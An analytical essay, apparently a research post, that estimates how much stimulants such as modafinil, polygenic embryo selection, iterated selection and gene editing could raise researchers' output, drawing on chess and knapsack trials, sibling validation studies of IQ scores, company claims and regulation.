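All of these slopes come from comparing different people, not from measuring the same person before and after a treatment. Someone whose IQ has been 2 points higher since childhood has had decades to learn a little more each year, get into a slightly better university and meet better colleagues. Taking modafinil for a day provides none of these advantages, so the slopes should overstate the effect of a temporary gain. They would fit gains that begin early in life better.

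An experiment could settle how much higher ability increases research output by raising the ability of randomly chosen researchers and counting their results years later, but nobody appears to have run one. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule describe a randomized trial of an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics with 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries, but it tests whether the students learn more, which is far from measuring research output.

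Two other problems make the slope too low. The first is measurement error in ability tests. If the tests have a reliability of 0.8, the increase per point of true ability is a quarter larger, or 1.24% instead of 1.0%. Hiring can also hide part of ability's effect. Suppose a laboratory hires people whose ability and determination together pass some standard. Those with less ability must have more determination to get in, so among the people hired, ability seems to matter less than it would if one person's ability rose and their determination stayed the same.

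A narrow range of ability among researchers lowers the correlation between IQ and output, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the formula, because the extra output per IQ point can stay the same. The formula would fail if the benefit of ability levelled off above an IQ of, say, 130. The Olympiad results and the American study both suggest that it doesn't level off, at least in mathematics and science.

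### The few people who produce most

Research output is very unequal. The Olympiad participants published about three mathematics papers each on average, but more than three-quarters of them never took a doctorate in the subject, so the average is not typical. In many sciences, the number of authors who write n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern Alfred Lotka described in 1926. For every 100 people who write one paper, about 25 write two and one writes ten.

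An SD of 48% is too small for a field like that. If output follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of very productive people, an SD of 48% means that the top tenth of workers produce about 20% of the total. For the top tenth to produce half, the SD would have to be about 200% of the average. Putting 200% into the formula gives modafinil a gain of 7.4%, but a straight-line formula fits such lopsided data badly. It is better to work with the logarithm of output, so that each extra bit of ability multiplies output by the same factor. The SD of the logarithm is then 1.27, and the gain is

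0.12 × 0.31 × 1.27 ≈ 0.047

or 4.7%, which is 2.6% per IQ point. This assumes that ability correlates with the logarithm of research output as strongly as it does with supervisors' ratings.

Average gains can also understate the effect on rare results. Suppose that a breakthrough takes performance 3 SDs above the average researcher's, a level that about 13.5 people in 10,000 reach. Modafinil's 0.12 SDs of ability would raise performance by 0.12 × 0.31 = 0.037 SDs, and about 15.2 people in 10,000 would then reach that level. Potential breakthroughs would rise by 13%, compared with 2% for ordinary output, a pattern that resembles the steeper Olympiad slopes for Fields Medals. But the increase is fewer than two people in a field of 10,000, and it depends on the drug helping the best researchers as much as everyone else.

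Paper counts are also a poor measure of alignment progress. A paper that shows why a class of solutions must fail counts the same as one that slightly improves a benchmark score. Agarwal and Gaule point out that Olympiad problems have known solutions and that students must solve them quickly and alone, while mathematical research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. Alignment research differs even more from the Olympiad, because researchers don't agree on what a solution would look like or whether one exists. If IQ helps more with solving well-defined problems than with finding the right problem, slopes from mathematics overstate how much it would help alignment research.

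The formula also gives strange answers for large gains. A gain of 105 IQ points, tsvibt's target for an average person, would only double output:

7 × 0.31 × 0.48 ≈ 1.04

The logarithmic version makes output about 16 times as large. Both versions extrapolate far beyond anyone in the data. If a project needed only two or sixteen times one person's output, it could hire more people. The formula is a reasonable way to value a gain of a few IQ points, but we can't use it to predict whether a person with an IQ of 205 would have ideas that ordinary researchers never would.

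### Chess on stimulants

The second route avoids these problems by giving people a drug and testing them on a task closer to real work. *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017) tested 39 male players in a double-blind crossover trial. Each man took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine and a placebo at different times, and played about twenty 15-minute games under each treatment against a computer program set to his strength.

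Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs had a detectable effect on the results. All three made players think for longer, and more of them ran out of time and lost. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, modafinil and methylphenidate improved scores. *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, put the improvement at about 0.05 points per game, where a win is worth 1. It compared this to playing with the white pieces every time, or to rising from number 5,000 in the world to number 3,500. For evenly matched players, 0.05 points is worth about 35 points on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess.

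The result that excludes games lost on time is the wrong one to convert. Excluding those games removes a harm the drugs caused and keeps the benefit. It also breaks the randomization, because games that run out of time are probably the long and difficult ones, and the drugs changed how many of these stayed in the comparison. The trial gives reasonable grounds to think that people who take these drugs think longer and choose somewhat better moves, but it doesn't show that they achieve more in a given time.

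Even without a 15-minute clock, researchers have a limited number of hours in a week, so one who spends longer on each problem gets through fewer of them. Slower, better thinking would be worth the extra time on a problem that quick thinking can't solve at all, but the result over all the games is the better guide for routine work.

### More effort on the knapsack problem

In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested people on the knapsack problem, a puzzle that rewards systematic thought. Participants see ten or twelve items, each with a weight and a value, and try to find the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. Checking every combination takes far too long, and simply taking the items with the most value per unit of weight often fails.

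Forty healthy adults with an average age of about 25 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took 200 mg of modafinil, 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo, in varying order, and started the problems 90 minutes later. Each person tried eight problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. The software added up the weights and values, so the task depended less on arithmetic and memory than a paper version would.

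Participants found the best solution in about half of their attempts. With the three drugs combined, the estimated effect on this success rate was negative but compatible with chance (p = .11). That p-value implies a change of about −8% in the number of correct solutions, with a 95% interval from about −18% to +2%. The total value that participants packed fell by a small but statistically significant amount (p = .02). The trial's registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), lists accuracy as the main outcome and closeness to the best possible value as a secondary one. The lack of a clear effect on correct solutions therefore deserves more weight than the small loss of value.

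People put more effort into the problems when they took the drugs. On methylphenidate they spent about 50% longer on each problem, as Good Morning America reported. If they solved the same share of problems, they solved a third fewer per hour. On modafinil the increase in time was less than a third as large and could have been due to chance. These hourly losses may overstate the harm, since participants rarely reached the four-minute limit and had little reason to hurry.

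Bowman and colleagues concluded that the quality of effort fell, which they measured as the value gained per move of an item into or out of the knapsack. This measure falls automatically when people make more moves and end up with the same result, so on its own the drop mostly shows that the extra moves didn't help. Better evidence is that the first full knapsack people put together on the drugs shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that they searched less systematically from the start.

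The drugs also seemed to harm the performance of the people who did best without them. Participants with above-average productivity on the placebo tended to be below average on each drug, and the correlation between productivity on the placebo and on modafinil was −0.55. Some of this must be luck, because people who happened to do well in one session would probably do less well in another whatever they took, and varying the order of the drugs doesn't prevent that. But luck alone would shrink their advantage towards zero, not turn it into a disadvantage. With only 40 people, the reversal needs confirmation in a new trial. If it is real, it is a strong reason against using stimulants for alignment research, which depends on the people who already do best.

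The same participants took short tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and inhibition, the kind of tests behind the effect size of 0.12. A drug's effect on a person's scores in these tests did not predict its effect on the same person's knapsack results. With 40 participants, the study could reliably detect only a fairly strong relationship, so a weaker one may exist. Still, the IQ route depends on gains on short tests carrying over to complex work, and the study found no evidence that they do.

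The drugs may be more useful for research than for the knapsack problem. Bowman and colleagues note that stimulants have mildly improved performance on tasks with uncertain rewards, where trying things at random can be a good strategy. A researcher looking for a new idea might also gain from being less systematic. Nobody has tested this on research problems that take weeks.

### Longer hours

Many people take stimulants to keep working, and the extra effort in the knapsack trial suggests that the drugs make people persist. If quality stays the same, one more hour in an eight-hour day adds 12.5% to output, about seven times the 1.8% gain from the IQ route. A researcher could also get that 1.8% by working about nine minutes longer without a drug.

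Output is hours multiplied by output per hour, so a fall in output per hour can cancel the gain from working longer. If someone adds one hour to an eight-hour day, an 11% fall is enough to do this. An extra hour on two days a week adds 5% to the output of a 40-hour week, or 2.5% if the person is half as productive during those hours. Lost sleep could cancel the remaining gain by reducing output the next day.

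Longer hours add nothing if researchers below a certain level of ability never make decisive progress. They help when the work consists of many steps that a competent person can certainly complete, such as running experiments or checking a proof.

### Comparing the answers

| Method | Change in output for modafinil | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IQ route, ordinary complex job | +1.8% | compares different people; uses supervisors' ratings |
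| IQ route, very unequal output | +4.7% | assumes the same correlation for research |
| Chess, all games | no effect found | 39 players; strict time limit |
| Chess, without games lost on time | +0.05 points per game | leaves out a harm caused by the drugs |
| Knapsack, correct solutions | −8% (−18% to +2%), three drugs combined | 40 people; problems that take minutes |
| One extra hour in an eight-hour day | +12.5% | assumes that quality stays the same |

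The two routes do not strictly contradict each other. Neither trial was large enough to detect a 2% improvement, and the knapsack interval just includes 1.8%. But the trials measured the drugs' effect directly and found no gain over all attempts. They also suggest that a drug may improve alertness on a short test but make people slower or less systematic on a long problem, in which case the IQ route would overestimate the gain. For modafinil, 1.8% is therefore an optimistic estimate, and zero or a small loss is quite plausible. If the drug covers three-tenths of a researcher's working hours, as in the last section, the optimistic estimate is about 0.5% over the week.

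The estimate of 1% per IQ point is more defensible for lasting gains in general ability, because the slope comes from people who had their advantage for life. A reasonable range is 0.5% to 2.6% per point. The low end uses the newer correlation of 0.23 and an SD of output of 32%, and the high end uses the calculation for very unequal output.

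## Projected gains from embryo selection

Embryo selection would raise a person's ability from conception, so it would provide the lasting advantage that the figure of 1% more output per IQ point describes. It builds on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs from a woman, fertilize them in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. To select for intelligence, a laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and computes a polygenic score, which predicts IQ by adding the estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. The procedure doesn't change any embryo's DNA.

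The most favourable recent estimates put the gain at about 7 IQ points when parents choose the best of ten embryos. Like every other figure for embryo selection, this is a projection, because nobody has tested a selected child as an adult. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, dates the first birth after selection on polygenic scores to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is about six. Researchers estimate the gain by measuring how well the scores predict differences between adult siblings.

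### The selection formula

expected gain = i × r × √½ × 15

Here i is the selection intensity, the expected value in SDs of the best of n random draws. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

The √½ appears because the embryos are siblings. Each embryo gets a random half of each parent's genes. If people choose their partners at random, half of the genetic variance in a population is between families and half is between siblings. A couple can select only from the second half, so the genetic standard deviation among their embryos is √½, or 0.71, of the population's.

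The within-family accuracy, r, is the average IQ difference, in SDs, between siblings whose polygenic scores differ by one SD. Researchers have to measure it within families because a score can predict IQ among unrelated people for reasons that don't help parents choose between embryos. Suppose some variants are more common in well-educated families, whose children also go to better schools. These variants would help predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but they wouldn't help a couple choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same family.

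Multiplying the constants gives a gain of 10.6 × i × r. Doubling the accuracy, r, doubles the gain, but going from five embryos to ten raises it by only about a third. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for more powerful genetic methods, estimates a gain of about 6 points with 10 embryos, 10.5 with 100 and 11.5 with 200. Repeated rounds of selection, covered in the next section, can avoid these diminishing returns.

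### Earlier estimates

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated what a perfect genetic predictor could achieve. A blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), describes their table, which came from a simulation of 10 million couples. They assumed that the genetic differences between siblings have an SD of 7.5 IQ points, and found that the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points over a random one:

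1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5

An SD of 7.5 points corresponds to r = 0.71 in the formula, meaning that genes account for half of the variance in IQ, and even a perfect reading of them can't predict the other half. Selecting the best of five embryos would gain 8.7 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

Real scores were much weaker. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, found that a score explained 4.3% of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated embryos for each couple. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo was about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 points with ten. These figures may have been too high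 because the men were not siblings, so part of the score's accuracy may have reflected family background.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated how far scores might improve. If a score captured all the effects of common variants, which the analysis put at 33% of the variance in IQ or more, the best of ten would gain about 9 points. That estimate came from studies of unrelated people. A later study of siblings found that common variants explain only about 14%, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used this as a ceiling:

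1.54 × √0.14 × 0.71 × 15 ≈ 6

The best score available when that article appeared explained 4.9% of the variance, which gives a gain of about 3.5 points for the best of ten embryos. According to the article, a new algorithm was unlikely to do much better, because comparisons of methods had found that simple ones predict about as well as complicated ones.

### The 2026 validation study

In 2026, researchers at Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, reported a score that would be much more accurate than its predecessors. They built it mainly from UK Biobank, a large British database whose participants gave DNA samples and, in many cases, took a 13-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The researchers reworked the database's cognitive measures to bring out their genetic component and added published results on related traits. They left out educational attainment because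 it predicts poorly within families. They also excluded siblings when building the score so that they could test it on them.

In 4,642 pairs of these siblings, a one-SD difference in the score was associated with a 0.355-SD difference on the reasoning test. The figure was 0.363 in 736 pairs of American siblings and fraternal twins aged 9 or 10, who had taken ten tests. At an accuracy of 0.355, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos gives a gain of 4.4 IQ points, and choosing the highest-scoring of ten gives 5.8.

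Those gains may be too low, because the British test takes only a few minutes and has a reliability of 0.61. Dividing by the square root of the reliability corrects for the measurement error:

0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456

The corrected American figure is 0.408, and the weighted average of the two figures is 0.448. Using this average, the gain becomes 5.5 IQ points for the best of five embryos and 7.3 for the best of ten.

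The correction is fair only if the score predicts general ability rather than skill at one short test. The researchers checked this with a latent-variable model of eight tests taken by about 36,000 people in UK Biobank. The within-family accuracy for general ability was 0.44, almost the same as the corrected figure. So 7.3 is a better estimate than 5.8 of the effect on a full IQ test, if the score works as described.

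An accuracy of 0.448 means the score explains about 20% of the variance, more than the supposed ceiling of 14%. The two figures may be compatible, because the sibling study behind the ceiling also used imperfect tests. If their reliability was also about 0.61, the ceiling for true ability would be 0.14/0.61, or 23%, and the best of ten embryos could gain nearly 8 points.

The study also compared siblings on outcomes outside a test, which is rarely done. For each SD of difference in the score, the higher-scoring sibling's occupational status was 0.157 SDs higher on average, and family income was 0.104 SDs higher. The best of ten embryos would be about 1.09 SDs above average on the score, so its expected occupational status would rise by about 0.17 SDs. Status is not research output, but comparing siblings avoids a weakness of the evidence in the last section, which compared people from different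 families.

Outsiders can't check the main result, because Herasight has not disclosed how it calculates the score. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for the full algorithm. The researchers refused, saying it was part of a commercial product. Two reviewers accepted this, and the third strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless it included the details. The editor published it with a note that nobody can independently verify the score's accuracy, although other findings can be checked. All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and the company paid for the research. One of the journal's associate editors is a consultant for Herasight but took no part in the decision.

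None of this shows that 0.355 is wrong. Herasight could settle most of the doubt without publishing its algorithm. It could let an outside team send it DNA data from siblings it has never seen and compare the scores it returns with test results the company doesn't have.

### The lower figure from British twins

Researchers working with the Twins Early Development Study, which follows twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, reported a much less favourable result in 2025. They studied fraternal twins, who are genetically as similar as ordinary siblings, with the advantage of being the same age. Their score came from a 2018 study of the genetics of intelligence. In early adulthood, its accuracy was 0.30 among unrelated people but 0.15 between twins, a drop of about half. The drop was 40% to 48% in childhood and adolescence, and only 12% among Herasight's British siblings.

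An accuracy of 0.15 gives a gain of 1.9 points for the best of five and 2.4 for the best of ten. The low accuracy is probably not an artefact of using twins, because the same researchers found that a score for adult height kept 87% of its accuracy within families.

The two studies may differ because of who took part. The twins were representative of British families with children of that age, whereas UK Biobank volunteers tend to be better educated than average. If the volunteers' families resembled one another more, family background would contribute less to the score's accuracy among unrelated people, and the score would lose less accuracy when used to compare siblings. When the twin researchers controlled for the parents' education, jobs and income, the share of accuracy that remained within families rose from 57% to 78%, averaged over cognitive and educational traits, which gives some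 support to the importance of family background. But the American sample in the Herasight study was meant to be broadly representative, and the score lost almost no accuracy within families there, although with only 736 pairs the result is also compatible with a loss of up to about 30%.

The choice of score is a less convincing explanation, because Herasight's researchers say they reached the same conclusion with a benchmark score built from public data, including results from the 2018 study that the twin researchers used. Chance may have contributed, since the twins' adult accuracy of 0.15 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.23, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap because the twins showed a similar loss at every age.

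For parents, how well a score predicts within families matters more than the proportion of its accuracy that is lost there. Herasight's score has a corrected accuracy of 0.52 among unrelated people. If half of that disappeared within families, the best of ten embryos would still gain about 4.2 points, because the score is much more accurate to begin with. A reasonable range for the best of ten with the newest score is 4 to 7 points, if Herasight reports its measurements honestly and the pregnancy succeeds.

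| Basis of the estimate | Accuracy (r) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect genetic predictor (Shulman and Bostrom) | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| 2019 score (Karavani and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Ceiling from sibling data (*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*) | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Score from 2018 data, adult twins | 0.15 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
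| Herasight score, as measured | 0.355 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Herasight score, corrected for test error | 0.448 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

### How much one child could differ from the average

The gains in the table are averages over many families. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, an average gain of 7.3 points means a selected child would outscore an unselected sibling about 70% of the time.

Results for height suggest how selection for IQ might turn out. Karavani and colleagues used a height score that explained about 24% of the variance among unrelated people, close to the 27% that Herasight's corrected figure implies for ability. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos for height gives an expected gain of about 3 cm, or half an SD, which is equivalent to 7.3 IQ points. They applied the score to 28 large families with grown children, averaging nearly ten per family, and treated the children as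 if they were embryos to choose from. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families, and in 5 families that child was shorter than the sibling average.

They also worked through an example for IQ, with parents of average intelligence and a polygenic score that explains 15% of the variance. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an expected IQ of about 106. Even if the score and the parents' IQs together captured every genetic influence, the 95% interval for the child's IQ would run from 88 to 125, and about a quarter of the selected children would have IQs below 100. Embryo selection could raise the average IQ of a large group, but it would be a poor way to produce one exceptionally intelligent person.

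A child born now will also grow up in a different world from the adults whose data the scores are based on. Karavani and colleagues warn that the effects of genetic variants may change with time and place. Variants that helped an earlier generation do well on tests might matter less, or more, for a child at school in the 2030s.

### What reduces the gain

According to Karavani and colleagues, a typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. Few couples therefore have ten to choose from. The share of embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes is 35% when the mother is 35 and 60% when she is 40. Additional cycles would provide more embryos, but each cycle is expensive and uncomfortable, and the mother is older each time.

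The best embryo may also fail to implant, or the pregnancy may end in miscarriage. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with an even chance of leading to a birth, and they try them from highest score to lowest. If they have a child, the average selection intensity is 0.66, compared with 1.16 if the top embryo always led to a birth. This reduces the corrected gain from 5.5 points to 3.1.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used records from two groups of IVF patients to model such losses in more detail, including eggs that never became usable embryos and embryos damaged by freezing. With the polygenic scores available in 2016, the expected gain was 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other, compared with about 3 for the best of ten under ideal conditions. If the same proportions applied to the Herasight score, a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to between 1 and 1.7. Younger and more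 fertile couples would presumably do better.

Most parents care about other traits besides IQ. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, discusses why most do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. If parents give equal weight to several unrelated traits, the gain in each is divided by the square root of the number of traits. Adding one health score to the IQ score would reduce the 3.1-point IQ gain in the five-embryo example to 2.2 points, and adding three would reduce it to about 1.6.

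Selecting only for IQ has drawbacks, because some of the variants that raise IQ also affect other traits. Karavani and colleagues warn that choosing a high-IQ embryo would increase the risk of autism and anorexia. The Herasight researchers looked for such side effects in American children and found mostly favourable associations, with no increase in autistic traits. But the children were unrelated, so family background could have hidden a harmful effect. The effect on conscientiousness matters more for research. The genetic correlation between IQ and conscientiousness appears to be about −0.25, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, so an alignment project that selected on IQ alone might lose a little of the persistence that long projects need.

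The projected gain depends on ancestry because most of the people in the underlying studies had European ancestors. In the American data, Herasight's score kept 89% of its accuracy in Hispanic children, 66% in African American children and 59% in East Asian American children. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then gain about 4.8 points in an African American family and 4.3 in an East Asian American one, instead of 7.3. The East Asian American figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 136 children.

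The √½ in the formula also slightly overstates the gain. People tend to have children with partners of similar intelligence, which makes the embryos more alike and leaves less variation to select from.

Given these losses, an ordinary couple using one IVF cycle can more realistically expect 1 to 3 points than the 7 points in the headlines. That is similar to the naive estimate of 1.8 points for modafinil, but the child would keep the gain for life.

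### What companies sell

Several companies already sell polygenic embryo screening, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*). Not all of them advertise screening for intelligence, but Herasight screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity (Stein 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, NPR).

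Cost limits who could use the method. In *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'*, Martschenko and Trejo say that one IVF cycle in the United States costs $15,000 to $20,000 and that most couples go through three or four cycles to be successful. Screening is extra. For example, Genomic Prediction charges $1,000 per embryo and Orchid charges $2,500. One patient told CBS News, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, that she had paid Nucleus about $10,000. Martschenko and Trejo use "snake oil" to describe the current scores for most traits and diseases, though they expect accuracy to improve in the coming decades.

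The boldest recent claim came from Nucleus, whose founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced a set of models called Vitruvian on 18 September 2026 and said that its intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) traces this number to a company white paper, where 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who don't use the test would get a random embryo, so the expected gain from selection is the gap between the highest-scoring embryo and the average one. That gap is half as large, about 7 points with ten embryos, and about 5 points with five.

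These smaller figures agree with the selection formula. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, after correction for test error. That corresponds to an accuracy of 0.44 and gives gains of 7.1 and 5.4 points. This is close to Herasight's result but confirms it only weakly, because Nucleus also has a product to sell and both companies tested their scores on siblings from UK Biobank.

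A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest, because the company's evidence did not establish this. Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker found no ruling by early November. The criticism is compatible with a real average gain. Selecting embryos by a score can raise the average by several points and still usually miss the smartest of ten, just as selecting by the height score missed the tallest child in three-quarters of the families.

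Some clinics offer polygenic embryo screening, but in December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called it "nascent and unproven" and concluded that clinics should not use it on patients yet. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, reports that other professional societies have given similar warnings and that the test is not part of standard care.

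American law largely lets clinics and parents decide which traits to screen embryos for. The United States had no rules on this when Karavani and colleagues reviewed regulation in 2019, and Live Science still describes the technology as dangerously underregulated. In 2019, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only for a high risk of a serious medical condition, Britain limited it to an official list of conditions, and China and Israel did not permit selection for traits such as intelligence.

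## Projected gains from iterated selection and gene editing

Choosing the best embryo from one couple gives a few IQ points, and adding more embryos soon stops helping. The methods projected to give 50 points or more either repeat the selection many times in the laboratory or edit the DNA directly. Nobody has used any of them to raise a person's intelligence, and each depends on at least one step that doesn't yet work in humans. Those projections come from multiplying a polygenic score's accuracy by an amount of selection, or from adding up the estimated effects of hundreds of variants.

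### Repeated embryo selection

In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would make embryos, compute their polygenic scores, and take stem cells from the highest-scoring ones. It would grow those stem cells into eggs and sperm, then combine these to make the next generation of embryos. Only an embryo from the last round would go into a womb, so several generations could pass in a few years.

Each round starts from parents with above-average scores, so the gains add up. With ten embryos per couple and Herasight's corrected accuracy of 0.448, one round adds about 7.3 IQ points. If each later round added as much, five rounds would add 36 points and ten rounds 73. Shulman and Bostrom, who assumed a perfect genetic predictor, put the gain below 65 points after five rounds and below 130 after ten.

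These totals require many unrelated parents. If the laboratory never crosses relatives, a child produced by five rounds descends from 32 founders, and one produced by ten descends from 1,024. Five rounds would take about 310 embryos: 160 from 16 couples in the first round, then 80, 40, 20 and 10 in the next four. Each founder would contribute about 3% of the child's DNA, so few couples would regard the result as their own child. A project could use fewer founders, but crossing relatives leaves less variation to select from and makes a child more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful variant.

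The gain per round would also shrink. Selection uses up the variation that the score measures well, and each reshuffling of the DNA separates some of the score's markers from the variants that affect the brain. Breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and recalculating the score, but that isn't possible with embryos because their IQ can't be measured.

The missing step is growing human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs this way in 2016 and bred pups from them. Half a dozen companies, including Conception and Ovelle, were trying to make human eggs when *How to Make Superbabies* appeared in early 2025, but none had succeeded. Copying the natural process is slow because eggs take a long time to mature, which would limit the pace of successive rounds of selection.

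### Selecting cells instead of embryos

Iterated meiotic selection would not use embryos until the end. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and produces eggs or sperm with a single set. A laboratory would trigger meiosis in cultured cells and grow each single-set cell into a small colony, because reading the DNA of a lone cell destroys it. The laboratory would then read the DNA of part of each colony and fuse cells from the best colonies in pairs. The fused cells would have two sets again and could go through another round.

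Selecting each half of the genome separately is more efficient than selecting whole embryos. The best of 100 random draws is on average 2.51 SDs above the mean. Among single-set cells from one person, scores vary by about half the population SD, so fusing two cells that are each the best of 100 adds

2 × 0.5 × 2.51 ≈ 2.5 SDs

to the score, compared with 1.8 SDs for the best of 100 embryos. Four such rounds, with 16 unrelated founders, would add about 10 SDs. A single draw would reach that level about once in 10²³ attempts.

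tsvibt estimates that more than 10 SDs of selection would cost very roughly $100,000 and take a few months, once somebody has found a way to trigger meiosis and keep the resulting cells growing. To convert this into IQ he uses a published score that explains more than 12% of the variance. He rounds that down to one-ninth, whose square root gives an accuracy of one-third:

10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 points

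By the same rule, a gain of 7 SDs requires 21 SDs of selection, or about nine rounds. The gain from a given amount of selection is proportional to the accuracy of the score, and the previous section's estimates of within-family accuracy differ by a factor of three.

| Accuracy of the score | IQ points from 10 SDs of selection | Selection needed for a gain of 7 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (score from 2018 data, adult twins) | 23 | 47 SDs |
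| 0.33 (tsvibt) | 50 | 21 SDs |
| 0.355 (Herasight, as measured) | 53 | 20 SDs |
| 0.448 (Herasight, corrected for test error) | 67 | 16 SDs |

The gain here also depends only on how accurately the polygenic score predicts differences within families, so tsvibt's estimate of 50 points is too high if family background accounts for part of the variance the score explains.

Chromosome selection is a cruder version that needs no meiosis in culture. A technician would use fine instruments to move chosen chromosomes from different sperm into one egg. If the laboratory could pick the better of two versions of each of the 23 chromosomes from both parents, and the chromosomes were equally important, the score would rise by about 2.7 SDs, or about 13 points at tsvibt's accuracy. Choosing the better of two whole embryos would raise it by only 0.4 SDs, because the good chromosomes could not be separated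 from the bad ones. *How to Make Superbabies* found almost no research on the method and guessed that a year's work costing $1 million to $3 million would show whether it is promising.

### From a genome to a child

A cell can have the intended genome and still be unable to become a healthy baby. Chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging, known together as the epigenetic state, control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry marks that ordinary cultured cells lack, and some genes must be active only in the mother's copy or only in the father's. tsvibt calls producing a cell with the right marks the main bottleneck. Biologists don't fully know what the right marks are. Chromosome selection is attractive partly because chromosomes taken from natural sperm should already have them.

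*How to Make Superbabies* presents super-SOX as the most promising method. Super-SOX is a modified protein that the biologist Sergiy Velychko and his colleagues used to turn skin cells into stem cells resembling those of a very early embryo. In mice, stem cells made this way grew into adults far more often than those made by the standard recipe, and 90% of embryos from one cell line led to live births. But the cells lost some of their parent-specific marks in culture. They also can't form a placenta, so each would need a donor embryo to supply one. Velychko needed about $4 million to test the method in marmosets and had about $100,000 by early 2025. At a minimum, the method would have to produce healthy monkeys before it was tried in people, and the mouse results don't show how likely it is to do so.

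In another approach, doctors would take the stem cells that produce a man's sperm, edit them and put them back in his testicles, where the body would do the difficult part of maturing them into sperm. Researchers have returned such cells to monkeys and the cells produced working sperm, but the researchers first used chemotherapy to clear out the existing cells. The child would get edited DNA from only one parent, which would roughly halve the gain.

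### Adding up the edits

Gene editing changes chosen letters of the DNA. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands and relies on the cell to repair the break, which sometimes introduces errors. Base editors chemically convert one letter into another without cutting both strands, and prime editors can also rewrite short stretches. Gwern's *Embryo editing* explains why editing could go much further than selection. Selection has to find a rare combination of genetic variants, and each further step requires a combination many times rarer, whereas each edit adds its own effect regardless of the others.

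The best-known projections come from Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who wrote online as GeneSmith and kman and later founded Bootstrap Bio, according to a Bloomberg article in the Jewish World Review. In *How to Make Superbabies*, they project that making 500 edits to an embryo would add about 50 IQ points, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would add about 12. They expect the gain from editing to be nearly the same from any starting point, because even very clever people have thousands of variants that lower IQ. By their estimate, a couple whose children would otherwise average 130 could expect an edited child to score about 180.

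The calculation begins with a study that compares the DNA and test scores of many people. Denecke and Korpan (2023), in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, put the number of variants that affect intelligence at 10,000 to 24,000, with an average effect of about 0.2 points each. The study can't usually tell which variant in a stretch of DNA is responsible, because people inherit DNA in blocks and neighbouring variants travel together. Suppose that a block is associated with a difference of 0.2 points and that the likeliest variant in it has a 50% chance of being the cause. The expected gain from editing that variant is

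0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points

and 500 such edits would add 50 points. Real blocks differ, so Denecke and Korpan rank the variants by expected gain and edit the best first, which means that the early edits add more than the later ones. They also correct for the poor reliability of the British test and for the tendency of people with similar IQs to have children together.

Editing is riskier than selection because it requires identifying the causal variant, and an edit to the wrong letter does nothing. When parents choose an embryo, or a laboratory chooses a cell, they get the whole block of DNA, including the causal variant, whether or not anyone has identified it. Herasight's tests on siblings therefore support selection but don't show that edits based on the same score would work.

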